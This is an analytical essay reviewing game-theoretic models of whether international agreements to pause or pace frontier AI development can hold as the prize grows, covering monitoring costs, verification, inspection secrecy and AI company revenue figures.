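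The country that wins the race receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also imposes an expected harm on both, from accidents, misuse or war. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) but also bears this harm. If the gain is larger than the harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the harm is larger, the game is a stag hunt, and both can stay at the baseline pace.

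The numbers from the simple test fit this model. Let *x* be 0.3, so accelerating alone adds 20 points to a country's chance of winning, and let the shared expected loss be 5% of 400, or 20. If A is 100 and B is 20, accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is less than 20, so each country holds back if it expects the other to. If A grows to 180, the gain is 32 and the agreement fails. If B grows to 100 at the same time, the gain is still 16. AI can therefore become far more valuable without making defection more attractive, as long as the country that comes second shares equally in the increase.

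Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in that round. If both countries use a grim trigger, one that accelerates is alone for only one round before its rival follows, so its advantage matters only if AGI arrives in that round. Ignoring what the countries earn in the meantime, the agreement holds if the chance of arrival multiplied by the gain from accelerating alone is less than the shared cost.

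In the one-shot game, with these numbers, the agreement fails once the gap between A and B exceeds 100. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the agreement holds up to a gap of 1,000, but if the chance is 50%, it holds only up to 200. An agreement could therefore survive a large prize while AGI is distant and fail as AGI gets closer, even if the prize never grows. Income earned before AGI arrives can also help sustain the agreement. When AGI is far off, a country that earns more each year under mutual restraint than in a mutual race would lose a lot of income if the agreement failed.

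In this model, a larger first-mover advantage always favours racing, partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that the size of the advantage does not affect the shared cost. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that the countries' choices could change if greater rewards came with greater danger.

### Tan's model: racing into an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a growing danger would not deter the parties to an AI race. In the model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when the first of them does. The leader pays for its investment. If the system is safe, the leader gets its value and, in the winner-takes-all case, the follower gets nothing. If not, both states suffer the same ruin.

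Suppose that the investment costs 10, the system is worth 40 and is 80% likely to be safe, and ruin would mean a loss of 200 for each state. The leader's expected payoff is 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and the follower's is −40. Each state would rather lead than follow, so each tries to deploy first, although both know that the leader can expect a loss.

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. With these numbers, a state prefers to lead once the system is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. Without a rival, it would deploy only above (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from ruin to 400 raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so greater danger lowers the expected payoff of the race without stopping it. A growing prize starts the race when it passes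 the lower limit.

The cancellation occurs because Tan compares leading with following, and a state that waits still faces its rival's deployment. If neither state deployed and both kept what they had, each would get 0, which is better than −18. In Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons, a state that refrains from a first strike survives if its rival also refrains, so ruin counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 62.5, and that threshold rises with the cost of ruin.

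Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues, in RAND's model, study a choice made before the race starts, whereas Tan studies states that are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. RAND's model gives the same result when a country expects its rival to accelerate. The country does best by accelerating too, however large the shared harm, because the harm will occur anyway. Tan's result therefore applies to an agreement that the parties no longer trust, but it doesn't show that a state would break one that it expects its rival to keep.

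### A model in which a moratorium can serve self-interest

Roussel and colleagues reach the result most favourable to a pause. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A safe win is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all case a safe loss is worth 0. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. The harm it does to each state is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

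In this model, if two equally capable states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

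In this model, unlike RAND's and Tan's, a state might hold back while its rival races, because the danger depends on the precautions of whichever state wins. The state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. In RAND's model, the full shared harm applies as soon as one country accelerates, whoever wins, and in Tan's, the follower can do nothing to reduce the risk. The models therefore differ mainly in whether a state can make itself safer by holding back. If restraint helps only when the rival also holds back, the outcome depends on trust. Otherwise, a state that fears catastrophe enough might pause alone.

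A pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. A state that had to give up the prize altogether would need a stronger reason to comply.

A larger prize weakens the case for pausing because the states' choices in the model depend on the ratio of the damage from a catastrophe to the value of a safe win. Suppose this ratio is 2, which is enough for equal states to sustain a mutual pause. If the prize doubles while the damage stays the same, the ratio falls to 1, and both states race. Spill-overs can reverse this. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of the winner's payoff, the lower threshold for sustaining a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and a ratio of 1 is again enough.

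A pause is harder to keep when the states are unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused. At a ratio of 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". Similar behaviour appeared in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

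### Whether the danger outgrows the prize

The main objection to the rising-cost argument is that the danger may grow faster than the prize. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how to make this comparison. In the model, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but using it carries no such risk.

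A firm that expects its rival to stand still keeps going as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster over the same period. If development adds 10% a year to profits and carries a 5% annual risk of disaster, a firm earning $1 billion a year and one earning $100 billion both continue. If the risk rises to 15%, both would rather stop. The size of the profits doesn't affect the decision because a disaster would destroy all of them, so a richer firm has more to gain from the next step and proportionally more to lose.

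This weakens the rising-cost argument in its usual form. Forecasts of the trillions of dollars that a pause would forgo are a poor measure of the temptation to defect unless we also know what the parties already have. If the permitted systems become more valuable during a pause, the parties have more to lose in a disaster. The temptation grows if the next generation of AI offers a larger percentage gain than before and the danger hasn't risen to match. A disaster would also kill a state's citizens, so a state would need an even larger gain to be tempted.

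The firms may keep racing even when the risk is high, because each wants to stop only if its rival does too. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop, because each knows that stopping will lead the other to stop. But if each has too little confidence that the other is rational, and suspects that it will never stop, both keep racing until disaster strikes.

No one has measured whether the risk rises faster than the percentage gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the risk rises steeply. In the model, three companies move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the companies choose full speed even though three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A shared rule limiting how much computing power each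 may spend on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

Each company in Gan's model has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to win the prize before the others do, and it ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%.

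These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its real size. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed he assumes. Still, the model shows that danger can rise steeply without slowing the race, even when every company is aware of it.

There is also little evidence about perceptions. Roussel and colleagues cite government action as a sign that fear is growing. In 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Governments gave up little by taking these steps. They funded testing and research without giving up any capability, so the steps are weak evidence of how much of the prize a government would forgo.

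Some people expect a serious but survivable accident to change that. Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will fail, because they leave the winner-takes-all contest intact. This depends on the same assumption as the rest of Tan's model, that a state which holds back gains no safety. An accident that convinced both sides that the other was now frightened enough to stop would change the game. (How companies behaved after real incidents is a matter for the historical record, which a later section examines.)

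### Safety research and the return of temptation

In Tan's model, as in the example based on Carlsmith's probabilities, safety research can weaken an agreement that states keep out of fear. If research raises the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, the expected payoff from deploying a system worth 40 rises from −18 to 36 − 20 − 10 = 6, and a state would deploy even if it trusted its rival completely. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a model with many rounds, where a state should pause until further safety work benefits it less than getting ahead of its rival would.

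Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) find the opposite. They again model two firms, but each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and advance only as fast as safety knowledge when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster progress on safety makes it easier to sustain the slower pace.

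Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because firms that develop only as fast as safety improves can then advance faster. Suppose joint development at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 5% a year. If safety improves at a fifth of full speed, pacing is worth more to the firms than racing only when racing carries a risk of disaster above 4% a year. If safety improves at four-fifths of full speed, a risk above 1% a year is enough. But even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop, they may race if the risk is low enough.

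The two results are compatible because they concern different agreements. Under a fixed cap, safety research makes breaking out safer without making compliance more valuable, so the temptation to break out grows. If the cap rises as safety improves, compliance becomes more valuable too. A rising cap therefore gives the parties a reason to welcome safety research instead of treating it as preparation for a breakout. It also requires them to agree on how safe the next step is, which Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms can see.

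### When the parties disagree about the danger

Real governments may disagree sharply about how much defecting adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the simple test, where defecting adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, a state that thinks it also adds 5 points to the risk of catastrophe defects once the prize exceeds a quarter of the loss. A state that puts the added risk at 1 point defects once the prize exceeds a twentieth of the loss. As the prize grows, the less worried state reaches its threshold first, however worried its rival is.

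Tan adds a case in which fear of catastrophe drives the race. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. If ruin means a loss of 200, deploying first reduces the state's expected loss by 0.05 × 200 = 10, which equals the cost of its investment, so it would race for even a tiny prize. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It increases with the size of the loss from ruin, so the states that fear disaster most have the strongest reason to be first. Both states can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

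On Tan's reading, the company leaders Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each used this reasoning, justifying their building of advanced AI partly on the grounds that others would build it less responsibly. People who believe this have a reason to hurry when they see evidence of greater danger, unless that evidence also persuades them that their rivals will stop.

### Minimax regret and the stag hunt

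Parties that cannot agree on probabilities might try to decide without them, as the essay *Why I think pause is impossible* does by applying minimax regret. Suppose a state values mutual compliance at 60, a successful breakout at 100, an open race at 50 and a detected breakout at 40. Extinction and falling under a rival's control are both worth 0. The table shows the state's regret in each situation, which is how far its outcome falls short of what the best choice in hindsight would have achieved.

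| What turns out to be true | Regret if the state complied | Regret if it broke out |
|---|---|---|
| The rival was secretly breaking out | 50 | 0 |
| The rival complied and detected the breakout | 0 | 20 |
| The rival complied and the breakout would have won | 40 | 0 |
| The rival complied and the new system killed everyone | 0 | 60 |

Without the last row, the worst regret is 50 for complying and 20 for breaking out, so under this rule the state should break out, which is the essay's argument. Including the last row raises the worst regret for breaking out to 60, so the state should comply, even though it considers extinction no worse than defeat.

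A larger prize can reverse the answer again. If a successful breakout is worth 130, a state might regret complying by 70, and the rule favours breaking out. If the state thinks extinction is much worse than defeat and values it at −100, the prize would have to exceed 220 for the rule to favour breaking out. The rule is a poor guide to whether real agreements would last, because it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one and its result depends on which disasters someone thought to put in the table.

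People who see the race as a stag hunt reply that the probabilities matter a great deal, especially the probability that the rival complies. Roussel and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman, who argue that racing brings such a high risk of war and loss of control that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states.

RAND's model shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. In the example with a gap of 80 between first and second place, accelerating gains a country 16 whatever its rival does. It also costs the country 20, but only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the shared cost arrives anyway. The country should hold back if it is at least 16/20, or 80%, confident that its rival will too. The threshold is 40% if the gap is 40, and 95% if the gap is 95.

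The prize can thus undermine an agreement well before it turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues recommend verification so that countries can show each other they are complying. If the prize grows while the perceived danger stays the same, verification has to become more convincing every year to keep the agreement as stable as it was.

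## A model of a monitored pause and the effect of a larger prize

Verification costs money, and a finding is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a second paper by Gan, accounts for both facts in a model of two countries that have paused AI development. The paper works out how much monitoring would deter a secret breakout and whether both countries would be willing to pay for it.

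Gan holds each country's payoffs fixed, so a breakout is worth the same in every month. The clock in the title refers to the growth of computing power, which shortens the response window. One of the model's inputs is the value of strategic control over advanced AI, and raising it shows how a larger prize would affect the same agreement.

### The price of deterrence

The two countries are a leader and a follower. Each values survival at Y, whoever controls AI, and values being in control at a further Z. If both pause or both develop AI, each expects half the control. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy both Y and Z, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Gan's baseline sets Y at 1 and Z at 4.

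| Payoff to one country | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 0.9 × (Y + Z/2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (Y + Z) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 0.6 × (Y + Z/2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × Y − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 0.7. Each country gets 1.5 more from a mutual pause than from a race, so each would spend at most 1.5 on monitoring.

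Suppose one country breaks out while the other complies. If monitors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. If they don't, the defector gets T. Complying is at least as good as taking that gamble when:

chance of a timely finding ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

At the baseline this is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The same fraction gave the minimum discount factor in the repeated game, where the rival always noticed a defection and cooperation depended on whether the defector cared enough about later years. In this model, cooperation depends on whether anyone notices the defection before it is too late.

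Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance that none arrives within a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). The least monitoring that deters a breakout is therefore:

*m* = ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / *w*

The logarithm is Gan's measure of how tempting a breakout is, and it equals 0.383 at the baseline. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. This low rate is enough because monitoring only has to make attempting a breakout unattractive. A government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

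Each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27, so neither accepts more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit, using unrounded values, gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause adds. Even with 12 months to respond, the most monitoring both countries would accept is enough to deter cheating but gives only a 49% chance of a timely finding, so it doesn't protect them reliably.

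### Why the window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind. If it advances in secret while the leader waits, it needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus any time it needs to restart.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The gap between the two countries' models doesn't change. But a secret programme that starts in month 12 has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, so it catches up sooner and the leader needs more monitoring to deter it.

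| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay it. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would last more than three times that long. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the countries reach this point earlier, in month 10.9. Halving the price of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes, while doubling the price prevents the agreement from starting.

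A treaty could slow a secret programme by controlling AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that so few companies make advanced AI chips that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A secret programme would then have to rely on chips hidden before the agreement began, unless it could misuse declared chips without the inspectors noticing.

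Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of enforcement. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China and others belonging to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As training methods improve, a violation needs fewer chips. Gan keeps the price of monitoring constant. If that price rises while the window shrinks, the agreement ends before month 18.9.

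### Raising the prize

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence on which to base the values of Y and Z. The results below come from putting different values of Z into the paper's formulas while keeping the other inputs the same, and they do not appear in the paper itself.

At Z = 2, T and C are both 1.6, so there is no temptation and the pause needs no monitoring. With a smaller prize, each country would pause whatever its rival did. When Z is between 2 and about 2.67, a country would break out if it expected its rival to wait, and the rival would wait because S exceeds R. Monitoring is useless in this range because neither country would restart after detecting a breakout. Above about 2.67, the threat to restart becomes believable.

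| Value of control, Z | Detection chance needed | Most each country will pay | Critical window (months) | Last date the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 1.5 | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| 8 | 50% | 2.1 | 8.91 | about month 11 |
| 16 | 60% | 3.3 | 7.45 | about month 17 |
| 32 | 65% | 5.7 | 4.95 | about month 28 |

(The dates for the larger prizes are estimates based on the catch-up times that Gan reports.)

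Doubling the prize from 4 to 8 shortens the agreement by about eight months, as people who doubt long pauses would predict, but doubling it again to 16 restores most of those months. A breakout becomes more tempting at each step, and the required chance of detection rises towards a ceiling of 70%. But the risk of catastrophe is 30 percentage points higher in a race than in a pause, so a larger prize also gives each country more to lose by racing, and each will pay more for monitoring. The temptation grows faster than the monitoring budget until the prize reaches about 8, after which the budget grows faster.

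This recovery depends on how much both governments fear a race. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 12% if one country advances and 15% if both do, instead of 20% and 40%. The critical window is then more than 32 months with a prize of 4 and about 50 months with a prize of 16. Neither country has that long to respond, so the agreement can't start, and over this range a larger prize widens the gap between the time needed and the time available.

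Gan also simulates a more dangerous scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed pause has a 2.3% chance. At the start of that pause, the leader would rather let a rival break out than restart the race and face those odds, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The countries would have to get through the first 6.1 months without any deterrent. By then, safety research has made a race look survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4.

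The recovery also assumes that monitoring costs the same however large the prize is. If the price of monitoring doubles while Z doubles from 4 to 8, the critical window rises to about 17.8 months and the agreement can't start. For the agreement to last until month 18.9 with a prize of 8, the price would have to fall by 23%, but it could well rise. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, verification hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, so a boom in data centres would increase the total cost.

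The countries' existing wealth matters as much as the prize. If Y doubles from 1 to 2 along with Z, the critical window is 6.82 months, almost the same as at the baseline, and the agreement still lasts about 19 months. Growing richer also made no difference to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An AI boom that enriches both countries during the pause may therefore not weaken the agreement, even if the gain from breaking it nearly triples, as it does here (from 0.7 to 2.0).

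Safety research can change how long an agreement lasts by as much as the prize does. Gan considers an agreement under which the follower matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. The simulated reduction in risk lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8% and moves the last date the agreement holds from month 18.9 to month 25.5. This assumes that a defector does not benefit from what it has learned. If the research instead cut the risk of a lone breakout from 20% to 15% and changed nothing else, the critical window would be about 8.8 months, and the agreement would fail around month 11, as it does when the prize doubles.

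### Rivals that are nearly equal

Much of the response window in the main example exists because the follower has far less computing power than the leader and depends on the leader's methods. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline price, the countries would refuse to pay for that much monitoring. At half the price, the critical window is 3.45 months, which is shorter than 4.4 months, so the agreement could at least begin.

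If the two are also equal in capability, a country that breaks out needs no time to catch up and is ahead from the first day. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country would make in the first 12 months of an all-out race, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is decisive, no agreement is possible.

A larger prize makes the agreement between equal rivals much shorter. With a decisive lead of 12 months, doubling Z to 8 shortens it from 12.4 months to just under 7. With a decisive lead of nine months, the same change shortens it from 5.7 months to about a week. (These figures are again calculated from Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper.) A government's estimate of how large a lead is decisive could therefore matter more than its estimate of what the lead is worth.

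Inequality doesn't always help either. A leader that is well ahead would probably win more than half of the control in an open race. As its share rises above half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out. The agreement ends in month 10.8 if the leader's share is 55%, and in month 2.9 if it is 60%. A wide lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it also leaves the follower less satisfied with the status quo. Gan's model treats these two effects separately, so it can't show which would be stronger in practice.

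The leader might cheat too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's chips are also multiplying. If the follower's response time also shrinks, and 12 months' worth of progress is decisive, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the mechanism, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. The finding that the window shrinks as computing power grows holds under most changes to the inputs.

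The model also treats each review date separately. A country that complies in month 10 counts on the full value of C, as though both sides would keep pausing to the end. But a government that expects the agreement to fail in month 19 should value it less in month 10, and might leave early. On the other hand, the model leaves out the value of renewing the agreement repeatedly, which gives the parties a reason to stay. It also assumes that findings are always true and that both sides see them, although a false alarm could end a pause that neither country had broken.

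A more basic assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes its paused models. But in Gan's simulation, the leader can stay paused for the full 36 months while the follower advances, then restart and still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth T only if the follower can do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as using its better models against the leader's networks. If it can't, the temptation is smaller than 0.7 and the agreement lasts longer than the model predicts.

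### The security cost of inspection

In Gan's model, monitoring costs the countries only money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is that inspections reveal secrets. Money is seldom the obstacle, because inspectors cost very little compared with weapons or war. In their model, one state could arm and another wants to be sure that it hasn't. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by using the information to attack or to arm against the weaknesses it has found. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states can't make a deal.

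Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could accept enough inspection to make cheating no longer worthwhile, and it would lose nothing by doing so. On this view, a growing prize is a problem only when the extra inspections it requires would expose something the inspected state can't safely reveal.

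Iraq in the 1990s is their most extreme case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Giving inspectors full access would have shown that Iraq was complying, but also how his enemies could reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

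The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s managed to limit large warships because they could check compliance without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections, fearing they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

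The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. An early American proposal would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the Americans later decided they couldn't accept it either. The final treaty opened far fewer sites. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors might have missed some violations, but both governments thought the checks were good enough and safe enough.

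A larger prize makes both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements harder to meet. Inspectors need more access to deter a state with more to gain. That state is also more tempted to expel them openly and start arming, so its rival must offer it better terms to stay. Offering those terms leaves the rival with less reason not to exploit what the inspectors have seen. This casts doubt on the recovery at high values of Z. Suppose inspectors can't achieve more than a 45% chance of a timely finding without exposing vital secrets. The agreement can hold with a prize of 4, which requires a 32% chance, but not with 8 or 16, however much the countries are willing to pay.

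For AI, secrecy seems to limit monitoring more than money does. In Gan's baseline, monitoring takes up more than half of the gain from cooperating on the first day. The summary of Plan A puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, which is small beside the stakes Gan describes. If that estimate is roughly right, the two governments could afford far more monitoring than in the model. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window would be about three weeks.

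The secrets that inspections could expose are harder to deal with. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous where the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work and takes place next to other sensitive activities. AI training meets the first condition. The second is less of a problem for now because private companies own most large data centres, but armed forces that find AI more useful will presumably run more of their own work in the same buildings. The military value of AI would then make inspections both more necessary and more revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this reason.

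Technology may ease the trade-off, as the missile sensor did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would record the data passing between chips, or the power they use, and check these records against the operator's declarations without revealing the model or its training data. The researchers consider this feasible, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices, and they expect states to be able to evade the technical checks until there is substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are.

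## Estimates of the economic and military value that restraint would forgo

Nobody has measured the value of controlling advanced AI, so Gan's model uses an assumed value. Premise 1 of the rising-cost argument, that the forgone value grows while restraint lasts, concerns the same quantity. The evidence on this premise is mostly indirect and consists of company accounts, growth forecasts, tests of hacking ability and comparisons of American and Chinese AI.

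### Existing value and forbidden value

A party that complies with a freeze on new AI models gives up only the value that the next generation of models would add. It keeps the value of the systems that the agreement still permits, and that value can grow for years as firms find more uses for them. Nobody can observe the forgone value because the systems that would produce it don't exist yet.

Suppose a country earns 100 a year from permitted AI when a freeze begins, and the next generation of models would raise that to 130. Three years later, it earns 200 a year from the old models. If the next generation would now raise this to 230, the country still forgoes 30 a year, but its percentage gain from defecting, which is what matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, has halved from 30% to 15%. If the next generation would instead raise it to 300, the country forgoes 100 a year. AI revenue is 200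 in both cases, so the country can't tell from revenue growth which case it is in.

Sales figures hint at the revenue that a freeze on new models would forgo. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. This figure is better evidence of what a company would lose by stopping alone than of what it would lose if a freeze bound every company. Customers moved to the new models because they were available, and under a general freeze they would have nothing newer to move to.

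The premium that customers pay for the best models is a closer measure. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, Yeni Şafak reports, so a lot of buyers are paying much more for a lead of a few months. This premium shows what the last advance was worth to commercial customers, but the next could be worth more or less.

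A freeze could also reduce that premium. The price of processing text with AI has already fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. If the leading models stopped improving while others caught up, prices would probably fall further, and customers would gain much of what the leading companies lost. A country could then keep the value it already gets from AI even if the freeze ruined some of its AI companies.

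An agreement can be designed to preserve the value that AI already provides. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, but companies would keep selling and might at first sell more than before. The proposal is for domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project warns that if rival states agreed to a pause without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time because neither could check what the other's chips were doing. Both countries would then lose existing value too.

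### What company accounts show

AI companies often report a run rate, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI's was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that several outlets put it at $70 billion in September 2026, but documents seen by the Financial Times showed about $50 billion. Investors had applied the 70% growth that the company later mentioned to a figure of $40 billion for August, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

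Anthropic has grown faster. The newsletter AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) puts its actual revenue at $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that its run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. But its quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. The two companies' combined sales have risen sharply since 2024, but too unevenly to support a forecast of what a pause would cost in its fourth or fifth year.

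Investors are betting on value that restraint would forgo as well as value that already exists. At its listing Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its run rate, which makes sense only if investors expect much larger profits later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi interprets the prospectus as resting the business on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which many proposed agreements would restrict first. The valuation is only a rough estimate of what restraint would forgo, however. Prospective investors had valued the company at about $2 trillion shortly before the listing, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and the share price does not separate profits that need new models from those that need only more customers.

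Capital spending is a similar bet. *United States vs China*, a market commentary (Heffernan, 2026), cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and four Chinese ones about $102 billion.

Such spending can make restraint more expensive even if AI becomes no more useful. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than its run-rate revenue in October. Its income depends on use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could lead to defaults. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the main risks in the prospectus.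 Even a pause that only stopped Anthropic's sales from growing would therefore leave it short of money.

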